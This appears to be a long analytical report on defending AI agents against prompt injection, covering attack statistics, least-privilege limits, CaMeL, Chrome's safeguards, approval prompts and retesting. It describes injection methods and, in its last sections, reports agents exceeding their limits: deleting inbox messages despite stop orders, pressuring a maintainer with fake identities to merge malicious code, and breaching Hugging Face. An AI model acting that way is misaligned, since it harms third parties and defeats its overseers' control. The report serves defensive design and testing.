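ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports the largest and most disputed figure, OX's claim that a flaw in MCP could put 200,000 servers at risk. The flaw is in how the protocol handles local connections, and OX says it lets attackers run commands on the server. According to OX, Anthropic and the makers of two related tools replied that the behaviour was "by design". The servers could still be unsafe, since Modbus was also working as designed when attackers used it. But OX only thinks the 200,000 servers could be vulnerable, and has not shown that an outsider can take them over.

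The OpenClaw figures cover its add-on packages, known as skills, rather than installations that an outsider can reach. gentic.news reports that in January 2026 Koi Security audited 2,857 skills on ClawHub, the main marketplace, and found 341 malicious ones (12%). A single coordinated attack accounted for 335 of them, and without it the share would have been about 0.2%. Straiker puts the share at about 5%, but it includes skills in a "grey area" as well as overtly malicious ones.

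### What OX's percentages refer to

In November 2026 OX published an analysis of 542,207 open-source components it had examined between July and October. The components were ordinary code packages from the npm and PyPI registries, MCP servers and agent skills. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 22% of flagged MCP servers contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, in which hostile instructions are part of the tool itself, for example in its description. The share was 26% for flagged skills, and 44% of those skills told the agent to send data out.

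These percentages cover only the components that OX had already flagged as suspicious, and Infosecurity Magazine doesn't give the number flagged. A company therefore can't use the 22% to judge how likely a new server is to be hostile. If OX had examined 10,000 servers and flagged 100, 22 of them, or 0.22% of the total, would contain hostile instructions. If it had flagged 2,000, the number would be 440, or 4.4%.

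Code that runs on installation or loading, a common sign of malicious software, appeared in 16% of the flagged servers and none of the flagged skills. A scanner that looks only for such code would have missed all the flagged skills. Watching for suspicious updates would also have missed most of the servers, since 82% were malicious in the first version OX saw.

### Which accounts people connect

Consumers had given agents access to email (36%), web browsers (33%), messaging apps (31%), cloud storage (29%) and calendars (27%), according to a survey from Menlo's report *2026: The State of Consumer AI*, quoted by TechRadar. Fewer had connected health apps (23%) or financial accounts (20%). Menlo is apparently the venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures, which published a similarly titled report in 2025 and invests in AI companies, including Anthropic.

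TechRadar gives no sample size and doesn't say whether these are shares of all consumers or only of those who use agents. If half of consumers used agents, 36% of users would be 18% of consumers. The figures also don't separate permission to read mail from permission to send it. The 20% figure for financial accounts may understate how much money is at risk, because a mailbox can also give access to other accounts.

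Noma Security, which sells security for AI agents, reports that a typical company has well over a hundred high-risk tools connected to its agents. Noma examined hundreds of popular MCP servers and skills and found that half of the servers that could send data out also took in outside text and had access to sensitive data. Zhao and colleagues had found hardly any single tools with all three abilities, but the servers in their study offered about nine tools each. A company that installs one server may therefore get all three abilities at once.

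### Why a theft can go unnoticed

A low number of known victims may mean that thefts are rare, or that people rarely notice them. If an email makes an accountant's AI assistant forward a client's tax return, the mail log will show a message sent from her account by an assistant she authorised, just as it would if she had asked for it. Even if she notices the message, finding the cause may be difficult. Noma points out that a company can see an agent load a skill and later delete a file, but can only guess whether an instruction in the skill caused the deletion.

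A company's security software may not record the theft of email through an AI agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* describes ShadowLeak, an attack that researchers demonstrated on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. The stolen email left directly from OpenAI's servers, where the victim's employer couldn't see it.

Five known victims would suggest about 500 thefts if victims noticed one theft in a hundred and traced it to an agent, or about ten if they noticed and traced half. The number of known victims isn't enough to determine which estimate is closer.

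Google's web study counted injections rather than victims and found few serious ones, which is some evidence against a large number of hidden attacks. But it didn't cover email, and Khodayari and colleagues warn that a site could show an injection only to AI agents and an ordinary page to all other visitors, including Common Crawl's crawler.

Decoys can reveal leaks that logs miss. Between July and November 2026, Dragos, the company that investigated the Lviv heating attack, submitted about two million prompts to AI services, each containing unique web addresses and login credentials. Strangers opened the addresses and used the credentials, according to *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). Dragos found evidence of break-ins, unauthorised access and poor data handling at the services, which are different problems from prompt injection. But the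 accountant's firm could use the same method by putting a fake password in a mailbox that its assistant reads. If somebody tried the password, the firm would know that data had leaked, but not how.

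## Limits enforced outside the model

A decoy password can reveal a theft only after the data is gone. To prevent the theft, the accountant's supplier can make the model harder to deceive, or it can limit what the assistant can do after it has been deceived. These limits belong in ordinary software, such as the harness, the mail service or the browser, because an attacker can't talk that software into making an exception.

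An instruction to the model is not an enforced limit, because the model may not follow it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Wang and colleagues tested BrowserOS, a browser agent whose standing instructions warn the model about prompt injection. With GPT-5.4-mini, hostile pages still made the agent carry data between sites more than 80% of the time in 21 of 50 combinations of site types.

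### Simple limits on the office assistant

The supplier can ask the mail service for permission to read mail but not to send or delete it. The service will then reject any request to send, whatever the model outputs. Read-only access prevents an injected email from making the assistant delete the accountant's messages, forward a tax return or send phishing emails in her name. It doesn't prevent the assistant from leaking data through a web address if it also has a browser.

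The agent can also have its own account. When a browser agent works inside the user's logged-in session, the website can't distinguish the agent's clicks from the user's. The security company Token describes this problem in The Hacker News' *We Built An Agent That Broke All of Our Security Rules* (2026). Token gave its own agent less access than the user. The agent can view dashboards but not change them, leaves secret fields blank and can't save anything without approval. Token could set these limits because it wrote both the agent and the application. An outside agent working in someone else's accounting program doesn't have them. A draft standard, Web Bot Auth, would let a website verify which agent sent a request, but not which person the agent works for.

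With a separate account, a hijacked assistant can reach only the invoices folder, and the logs distinguish its actions from the accountant's. If its credentials expire after an hour, a thief who copies them has little time to use them, but an injection can still misuse them within that hour. Keeping credentials where the model can't read them also helps. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* describes nono, a tool that keeps credentials out of the agent's memory and makes the operating system block access to sensitive files, so the model can't override the restriction. Nono suits agents on a developer's own machine better than ones that run for long periods on a server.

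A list of permitted destinations stops the assistant from writing to strangers or opening their websites. EchoLeak and the Superhuman flaw show how this can fail, since an approved domain may pass data on to anyone. A stricter rule would let the assistant open only web addresses returned by a trusted source, not ones composed by the model, which might contain stolen data.

The assistant can leave its emails as drafts for the accountant to send. She then has a chance to notice a wrong attachment or an unknown recipient, and an injection can't send many messages while she is away. But opening a draft that contains an image address may leak data, as in EchoLeak.

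The supplier can read strangers' mail in a separate session that has no access to client files. That session extracts the amount, date and invoice number, and a new session with access to the files receives only those three values. If the harness rejects anything that isn't a number or a date, an injected sentence can't get through. A free-text summary would be less safe because it could include the injected sentence.

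None of these limits ensures that the assistant's information is true. The assistant can still read an invoice with a criminal's bank details and draft a message asking the accountant to pay it.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a method for deciding which limits an agent needs. It lists three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
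- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, Meta says, an agent should have at most two of three capabilities within one session: processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three should run only with a person's approval or another reliable check. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, which concerns data theft, but it also covers harmful changes such as deletion and unwanted payments.

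Meta applies the rule to an email assistant much like the accountant's. The last column gives what each choice would mean for her:

| Property removed | Meta's method | Cost to the accountant |
|---|---|---|
| A | Read mail only from trusted senders | Invoices from new suppliers go unread |
| B | Give the agent no sensitive data, for example in a test environment | It can't match invoices to client files |
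| C | Send only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | She has to maintain a list or read the drafts |

An agent's configuration can sometimes change during a session. For example, the agent might research a supplier on the open web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens the firm's files. This loss has to be permanent because text from the web is still in the model's input.

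The main difficulty is deciding whether an agent lacks a property. A trusted client may forward a stranger's letter, or an attacker may have taken over her mailbox, so accepting email only from trusted senders doesn't fully remove A. An agent with only A and C can do damage without touching private data, for instance by sending spam from the firm's address. Meta says the rule supplements least privilege and doesn't cover spam, the agent's own mistakes or false information in its replies.

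The rule also relies on human approval for the agents people most want. Meta acknowledges that a user may blindly confirm a warning, and that the rule suits background work poorly, because asking a person for approval there is disruptive or ineffective. One example of such work is filing invoices overnight.

### How CaMeL handles one email

CaMeL avoids some of this by dividing up every request, so one agent can read strangers' text and still use powerful tools. Debenedetti and colleagues published the design in 2025 as *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains its parts and reports further tests. Ilia Shumailov worked on both papers, so the later tests are not fully independent.

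Suppose the accountant asks the assistant to find this morning's invoice from a printer and send her colleague Julie a summary. The printer's email contains a hidden instruction to forward last year's tax returns to an outside address.

1. A *planning model* receives the accountant's request and descriptions of the tools, but no email. It writes a short program in Python with three steps: fetch the invoice, have it summarised, send the summary to Julie.
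2. The harness runs the program and fetches the email. It stores the text under a name, such as "invoice", and the planning model never reads it.
3. The program gives the text to a second, *quarantined model*, which has no tools and can only return an answer. Even if the hidden instruction deceives this model completely, it can only write a bad summary.
4. Before the program sends anything, code checks where each value came from and applies the firm's security policies. The recipient came from the accountant's request. The summary came from the printer's email, and Julie is entitled to read it.
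5. The summary goes to Julie. The tax returns stay where they are, because no step in the program opened them or wrote to anyone else.

Step 1 provides *control-flow integrity*, which means that only trusted information determines which tool calls are possible and in what order. The email can influence a choice already in the program, such as "if the invoice is overdue, mark it urgent", but it can't add a step.

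The policies in step 4 are also necessary. If the accountant had asked the assistant to reply to the address printed on the invoice, the recipient's address would have come from the email. Control-flow integrity would allow the message, since the plan included a reply. A policy could use labels like those in Costa and colleagues' system to stop the assistant from sending private data to an address taken from the email.

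### Results on AgentDojo and its variants

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on AgentDojo against its standard attack and an adaptive one. The adaptive attack hijacked an undefended agent running GPT-4o-mini in 52.4% of cases. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall and reduced the standard attack's success rate to single digits, but it also caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the five models tested.

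Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for assistants made of several agents. A coordinating agent receives the request and delegates parts of it to others, such as an email agent and a calendar agent. Each model faced 949 attacked cases:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | CaMeL extended across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
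| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.5's attack success rate in these tests was already zero without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading this as general robustness, because stronger adaptive attacks might succeed. The better argument for CaMeL is that its protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. The team ran CaMeL without any security policies, so these results measure only the protection from fixing the plan in advance.

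The few attacks that got through CaMeL succeeded because untrusted data became trusted when one agent passed it to another. The team also demonstrated this separately, with agents that each followed CaMeL's rules. They asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, and planted an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinating agent correctly kept the database text away from its planning model, but it put the summary into its request to a notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model read the planted instruction and added an email to an outsider.

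The fix is to split each request between agents into a trusted instruction ("send the provided content to the recipient") and data that the receiving agent's planning model can't read. In an office assistant built from several suppliers' agents, every agent would need to support this split.

### What CaMeL cannot do

CaMeL has to plan its actions before it reads the data they involve. A request such as "do everything on my to-do list" gives it almost nothing to plan from, because the actions are in the list. A task may also need a step that becomes apparent only after CaMeL has seen a result, such as checking a contract mentioned in an invoice. An ordinary agent would open the contract, but CaMeL can do so only if the original plan provided for it.

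It can also continue with the wrong data. In some tests, an agent couldn't find records for the requested dates and returned records for nearby dates instead. The program had no step to detect the substitution, so the work continued.

On AssetOpsBench, a test of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The reduction was 13.4 points for the strongest two, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better planners seem to lose less, though a 13-point drop would still be noticeable in office work. Extending CaMeL across agents reduced completion by another 3.2 points on average.

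False data is a more serious problem. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tests attacks that imitate the structure of the data so that the model extracts the wrong value. These attacks add no instruction for the agent to follow. A payment plan might run as the accountant intended, but with an account number that the attacker supplied.

These attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time against undefended agents and 25.0% against CaMeL without policies. Adding ordinary policies lowered the rate only to 23.1%. It fell to 0% under a strict version that also tracks indirect influence, such as an untrusted value deciding which branch of the program runs. The same paper points out that complete policies are much harder to write for real workplaces than for a test. The accountant's firm would have to specify, for every tool, which sources may determine each field, and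 would still need a way to pay a new supplier.

### Less restrictive designs

Other systems restrict tool calls without fixing the whole plan first. Progent applies written rules to tools and their arguments, and can update the rules as the task proceeds. DRIFT derives permitted steps from the user's request and has a model judge whether new instructions conflict with that request. ROPE accepts a sensitive value, such as a payee, only if it can trace the value to the user.

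Ma and colleagues attacked all three defences with injections that another model revised over six rounds. That model was given only the success rate of each version, not which defence was running. With GPT-4o-mini as the target, attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent and 6.4% against DRIFT. PIGuard, a classifier that had blocked every standard attack, let through 28.0% of the adaptive ones. ROPE's good results need outside confirmation because Ma and some of his colleagues designed it. All these tests used small or older models, apart from one additional test on DeepSeek-v4-Pro.

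The wording of the user's request greatly affected how often attacks succeeded. When the request left the choice of action to outside content, as a request to complete a to-do list does, the standard attack succeeded against undefended GPT-4o-mini 87.5% of the time, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for two more precise kinds of request. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the success rate at or below 11% for every kind. Progent and DRIFT often did this by allowing only tools that read data, so the assistant could read the to-do list safely but might be unable to carry out the tasks on it.

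Progent and ROPE lowered the share of completed tasks by at most seven percentage points. DRIFT lowered it by 18 points on GPT-4o-mini and from 70.2% to 45.6% on Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Chrome's checking model and site limits

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explains how Google's Chrome browser combines fixed rules with models that make judgements. Unlike CaMeL's, Chrome's planning model reads web pages, so a hostile page can affect the actions it proposes. Before each action, a separate model, the *User Alignment Critic*, checks whether the action serves the user's goal and can veto it. The critic sees a description of the action but no unfiltered page content, so text on a page can't reach it directly. However, it may also lack the information needed to detect that a plausible action is wrong.

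Chrome also limits which sites the agent may use. A *gating function*, which receives no web content either, sorts the relevant origins into two sets. The agent can read pages from one set, and read, click and type on pages from the other. If the accountant asks it to copy a total from a supplier's site into her bank's payment form, the supplier's site could be readable and the bank writable, while her webmail would be in neither set. When the model composes a web address, a fixed check allows it only if it is a known public address.

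Parker says that Google's first version of this design tracked only the writable set. About two months later, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Chrome's agent could read a frame from another site. The full design would hide such a frame unless its site was relevant to the task, so the simpler first version may explain the result.

The last layer is the user, whose permission Chrome asks for before it opens certain sites, such as those for banking and medical information, and before it signs in with a saved password. It will also "try to pause" before a purchase, a message or another consequential action. A fixed rule covers the sensitive sites, but recognising a consequential action depends partly on a model and can fail. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) describes the same layers for business customers and lists contracts, payments and mass emails as points where the browser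 stops for approval. Both documents come from Google, and neither gives an attack success rate.

An outside test by the security company Zenity, presented in August 2026, suggests that the layers help but can still fail. Zenity attacked five AI browsers, and according to SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* (2026), Chrome with Gemini did best. The researchers couldn't make it tamper with the user's local files, and it opened a malicious address only when they supplied the address in pieces for the model to reassemble. But they did get Gemini to delete servers from an Amazon cloud account. The article doesn't explain why neither the critic nor a confirmation prevented this. Google was the only vendor to fix every flaw Zenity reported.

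Like the rule Trail of Bits proposed, site limits miss attacks that stay on one site. *SPIDES* (2026) compares defences for browser agents on five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. A check called SOPGuard asks for approval only when data crosses between sites. It needed fewer approvals but let more attacks through. It ignored attacks within a site and harmful actions that sent no data anywhere. The tests assumed that the user could always tell safe requests from unsafe ones.

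### What people approve

Real users can't always do that. Yan had 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and shopping, with no attacker involved. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the user's tasks and seven went beyond them.

People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the excess actions and approved 94.1% of the necessary ones. Approval varied by action. Only 20.6% allowed a public post saying that the user was travelling, 35.3% allowed the assistant to read recent bank transactions, and 88.2% allowed an unrequested call to the airport. Some of these choices may be preferences rather than mistakes, since a user may welcome the call.

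Each person in a second group set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This group blocked only 39.6% of the excess actions. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask", and they approved two-thirds of the excess actions that these rules referred to them. Writing rules reduced the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but didn't reliably save time once setup was included. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, which makes the difference between the groups less certain.

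*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests what an approval prompt should show. In one scenario, which could apply to the accountant's firm, a user asks the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An injected note makes the agent copy raw invoice rows into a report, and the agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, but the report contains the rows the agent copied several steps earlier.

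Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

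People clearly approved fewer unsafe requests when the prompt gave them more information. Organizing that information around the request's consequence may have reduced unsafe approvals further, but the study was too small to be sure. After adjustment, the unsafe approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower than with the log, with a plausible range from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests.

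They were probably also more alert than an employee would be. Half of the requests were unsafe and the session lasted about 20 minutes, whereas an accountant might approve thousands of harmless emails before an attack arrives. Earlier research on consent dialogs, which Hossain and colleagues cite, found that people accept familiar-looking requests out of habit.

People who see too many approval prompts may stop reading them or turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a routine command that ran a script but not what the script would do. The reports don't measure how often automatic approval leads to damage, since people rarely report sessions that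 go well.

Approval works better when the problem is visible in the request. With the consequence-based prompt, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved 7 of 40 unsafe requests that were recognisable from the action alone, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, and 22 of 80 whose danger depended on earlier steps. The accountant can easily notice a payment to a firm she has never heard of, but she would struggle to trace where each figure in a spreadsheet came from. Software can do that tracing. The same team's monitor, which records the source of every file, detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When it blocked actions directly, the share of harmful effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

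A sensible design would require the user's approval only for a few actions with serious consequences, show the exact recipient and amount, and let code decide whether to allow the rest. The harness must also carry out exactly the action the user approved, because approval gives little protection if the agent can change an attachment afterwards.

### What the limits cost and who can add them

The cheapest measures remove functions that the assistant may not need. The others require more time from the user or more work from the supplier:

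| Measure | Function lost | Delay | Work needed | Can a supplier add it to an existing product? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Sending, deleting and filing | None | Change the permissions | Yes |
| Own short-lived credentials | Little | Very little | Separate accounts and automatic renewal | Yes, where the connected service allows it |
| Permitted destinations | Contact with new people and sites | When somebody has to extend the list | A filter and its upkeep | Yes |
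| Drafts | Unattended sending | Until a person reads them | Small change to the send tool | Yes |
| Separate sessions | Tasks that mix strangers' text with private data | Extra model runs | Divide the workflow and define what passes across | Partly |
| Approval that shows consequences | Some legitimate actions that users reject | About 33 seconds per decision, against 16 for a basic prompt | A trustworthy record of where files came from | Partly |
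| Site limits as in Chrome | Use of sites the gating function rejects | Occasional confirmations | Changes inside the browser | Only if it controls the browser |
| CaMeL | 13 to 22 points of task completion in one benchmark | When a policy requires approval | A new harness, documented tool outputs and policies | No, it has to rebuild the agent |

Approval takes up the user's time every day, even if it looks easy to build. If the accountant makes 30 decisions a day at 33 seconds each, she spends about 17 minutes on them. With a basic prompt she would spend eight minutes, but if she missed unsafe requests at the same rate as the volunteers, she would approve more than half of them.

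CaMeL's planning model needs a description of each tool's output format before it receives any output, so someone has to document every tool. Peters-Gill and colleagues consider this a modest, one-time job. Writing and maintaining good policies is probably more work. A supplier could avoid rebuilding everything by using CaMeL for invoice payments, where the steps are predictable and a mistake is expensive, and leaving general questions about the mailbox to an ordinary agent with read-only access and no way to send data out.

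A company that can't change the harness may still be able to put a *proxy*, a program that inspects and forwards requests, between the agent and its tools. Yan built one for MCP servers. A model reads each tool's description and labels its likely consequences, and the proxy applies the user's rules to every call. In a simulation on 120 tools, chosen partly because they were ambiguous or risky, a "never" rule missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. The model also gave five of ten difficult tools different action labels on repeated runs. Yan concludes that the labelling is not reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself.

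A person could check the labels once, when the firm connects each tool, which would remove many of these errors. But the labels describe what a supplier says a tool can do. If the supplier of the payments tool later changes what the tool does without updating its description, the proxy will keep applying the old rule.

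## Testing again after connection

Every test result depends on the set-up the testers used, and a supplier can change that set-up in an afternoon. The results can then become outdated, just as a rule for a payments tool can. Repeating every test after every change would be safest, but few suppliers could afford it, so they have to work out which results each change has made unreliable.

### Changes that void a result

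Most of the trouble comes from four kinds of change:

| Change | Example | Results that no longer hold | Results that usually survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new source of outside text | A browser, or a folder clients can upload to | Injection tests, because no attack came by that route | Permission checks on the existing tools |
| A new private store | The payroll files | The estimate of what a theft would cost | Roughly, the attack success rate |
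| A new way to act | Sending mail | Any test scored by what the agent did | Accuracy at reading invoices |
| A new model or harness | An upgrade, or rewritten instructions | Nearly everything about behaviour | Limits that the mail service enforces |

Connecting a new store of private data changes the measured attack rate less than other new connections do, since the model reads the same emails as before. But a successful attack may now expose the firm's payroll records instead of its calendar, so the supplier has to decide again whether the old rate is tolerable.

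A new model needs testing again even though the developer offers it as an improvement and it often is one, because instructions that a supplier tuned on one model may be useless on the next. OpenAI's confirmation policy, for example, helped GPT-5.6 Sol much more than GPT-6 Astra. Small harness changes need testing too. Converting web pages to plain text takes only a few lines of code, but Khodayari and colleagues found that models obeyed hidden instructions more often in plain text.

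The supplier should classify a tool by what it lets the agent do, not by its name. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report that removing one of an agent's programming tools made no significant difference to how many hacking puzzles it solved, probably because the tools overlapped so much. Adding a second programming tool would invalidate little of the earlier safety evaluation, whereas a mailbox connector can by itself give the agent all three parts of the lethal trifecta (access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out).

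It helps to record the conditions each test result depends on, for example "holds only while the agent cannot send messages". Car makers apparently did not record that their security depended on cars being isolated from outside networks.

### Adding "send" to the assistant

Suppose the first version of the supplier's assistant could read mail, client files and the calendar. It had no browser and displayed its answers as plain text, so it had no way to send data out. The supplier ran 200 injection attacks by email, and no data leaked. Customers now want the assistant to send messages.

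The old version had 1 × 3 × 0 = 0 leak paths by the same count as before, and the new one has 1 × 3 × 1 = 3. The assistant can also do harm without stealing anything, by sending a phishing message in the accountant's name or a correct invoice to the wrong client.

The supplier can learn almost nothing about the new version from the 200 clean runs. The assistant had no send tool in those runs, so it would have passed even if every hostile email had fooled it. Checking the logs for attempted sends doesn't solve the problem, because a model without a send tool is unlikely to attempt one.

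Some of the earlier test results still apply. The assistant will probably read invoices as accurately as before, but the new tool's description is now part of the model's input, so a small sample is worth retesting. The supplier should also check again that the mail service rejects deletion, because it had to request a new permission to add sending, and some permissions allow more than their names suggest. An automated test that tries each forbidden action once takes minutes. The developer's chat tests remain of limited use because refusals in chat don't reliably carry over to tool calls.

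The rest has to be run with the send tool connected:

- Injection attacks that aim at sending, placed in email bodies, attachments and calendar invitations, by testers who can revise them. The goals should include forwarding a tax return and giving a client false bank details.
- Ordinary requests that are easy to get wrong. Seah and colleagues used tasks in which two possible recipients shared a name, and one in which a file of posts for publication had a password among them.
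- Improper requests from users, such as an employee who asks for a client's file at his private address.
- Plain useful work. An assistant that refuses to send payment reminders would pass every other test on this list.

If n independent runs produce no failure, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The supplier therefore needs about 300 failure-free runs to claim a rate under 1%, and about 3,000 to claim one under 0.1%. The runs should also use different attacks.

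Even then, the testers will have missed things that happen in real offices, so the supplier should release the feature in steps:

| Stage | What the assistant may do | What the supplier watches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write drafts | Recipients and attachments that people correct before sending |
| 2 | Send to colleagues | Messages that no user's request explains |
| 3 | Send to existing clients, without attachments | Replies that contain bank details or text from another client's file |
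| 4 | Send to anyone, with approval for attachments | First-time recipients, and attempts that the harness blocked |

Ten pilot firms with 50 messages a day each would give the supplier 10,000 messages over 20 working days. If none went to the wrong person, the rate of such mistakes is probably under 0.03%. That rate is little help in predicting how the agent would handle attacks, because attackers may not have written to any of the ten firms. The supplier can test for some attacks by emailing its own harmless injections to firms that have agreed to it, much as companies send their staff fake phishing emails. It should also decide beforehand what would make it switch off sending. One unexplained attachment sent to a stranger seems enough, since the attachment could be a tax return that can't be recalled, while sending can be switched back on the next day.

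### What makes agent tests hard to score

Government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the European Commission tried to assemble the kind of ready-made test a small supplier might hope to buy, using public benchmarks. They mainly wanted to find out what problems arise when people test agents, and Seah and colleagues are unusually frank in their report about how much went wrong.

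Half of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two unnamed models worked through 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. Some tasks were malicious, some were harmless but had an injection planted in the material, and some were harmless but ambiguous. The larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%. The best pass rates had reached about 99% in the network's previous exercise, which tested conversation.

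The drop probably reflects something real about agents, but the models, the topics and the meaning of "pass" also differed. An agent failed an ambiguous task if it couldn't operate its tools, and failed an injection task if it turned down the legitimate job. Annotators could leave a run unmarked if a technical fault made it impossible to judge, but the published formula for the pass rate still divides by all the tasks. About 30% of the harmless tasks in English ended in execution failures. An agent could therefore score badly without putting anyone's data at risk.

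Clumsiness can also make an agent look safer than it is. Some agents copied an injected instruction from a web page or social-media profile as if it were ordinary text, and passed the test. Seah and colleagues attribute this partly to unrealistic injections. They also warn that so many technical failures made it hard to tell how safely an agent would behave once it became more capable. After a supplier upgrades its model, attacks that used to fail may succeed, even if the model is no more likely to try to follow injected instructions.

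The simulated tools also caused problems. A search tool modelled on GitHub, the code-hosting site, rejected some search terms that GitHub accepts, so agents that searched as they would on the real site got errors. A few agents seemed to realise they were in a simulation. One applied for a social security number under a false identity it had invented, while remarking that people should use such simulations responsibly. In the English tests, the researchers noticed at least two such cases in the larger model and five in the smaller.

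The exercise used two language models to judge the agents' runs and compared their verdicts with those of people. One model disagreed with the human verdict in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. The models were usually more lenient than people. In one task, the agent had to move money out of stolen accounts, and the models judged the request harmless. They also tended to pass an agent that began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, which people counted as partial compliance. France's team proposed telling the model which kind of task it is judging, which would be easy because the testers already know.

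With errors that large, a judge could not detect a rise in leaks from 1% to 3%. For the send feature, the supplier can avoid this problem by having a program check the outbox, as AgentDojo does. A person still has to decide whether a message to a real client was appropriate.

The number of runs per task also matters. The fraud and leakage half ran each task once, while agents in the hacking puzzle half tried each task ten times. On the easier set of puzzles, one model had mixed results on 45 of the 79, solving them on some attempts and failing on others, and the other model had mixed results on 39. Running each task once before and once after a change would therefore show many differences even if the change had no effect. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so five runs per task is a sensible start.

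### Tests that reached real people

Using real services would solve the problem of unconvincing tools, but it can have drawbacks, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which took part in the joint exercise, found in July 2026.

AISI tested how well agents could attack a simulated network, in 122 runs across seven models. The agents ran on machines isolated from AISI's own systems but with access to the open internet, so that the agents could download the tools they needed. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests, to measure what the models could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations, in 10 of the runs.

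In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it admits that in several cases only someone's vigilance prevented harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and Sol took the other two. The actions occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) and 1 of Sol's 35 (3%). The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found. The set-up was also far from ordinary use. Some prompts wrongly suggested that no permitted solution existed, although agents also went beyond what was permitted in runs where they had what they needed.

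AISI had assumed that agents would use the internet to fetch software, not to approach strangers. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Each new model should have required a new decision, which AISI missed even though its job is testing. No one had told the agents not to deceive people, because that had not seemed necessary. General security monitoring flagged the problem on the fourth day, and staff stopped everything within an hour.

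In *Incident Report*, Willison (2026) was surprised that the agents had no network restrictions, but not by what followed, given that the filters were disabled. AISI calls such settings common practice in frontier evaluations. It has since started building detailed network controls into these tests and requiring testers to justify internet access. It is also adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route, and monitoring that can block actions during a test.

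Earlier that month, OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI attributed the incident to several models with reduced refusals for cyber tasks, including Sol and a more capable unreleased model. In this case, OpenAI had meant to keep the test contained. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI admitted nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI now requires monitoring for its most capable training runs, which increases the computing they need by roughly 20%. It also tightened sandboxing, network access and permissions across its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's disclosure,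 Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations.

These were hacking tests of very capable models with reduced safeguards, and an invoice assistant is unlikely to do anything similar. But if a supplier tests "send" on a copy of a real mailbox, the agent could email real clients in the address book. The supplier should direct test messages to a mail server that accepts everything and delivers nothing, on a machine with no other route out, rather than rely on asking the agent not to contact anyone.

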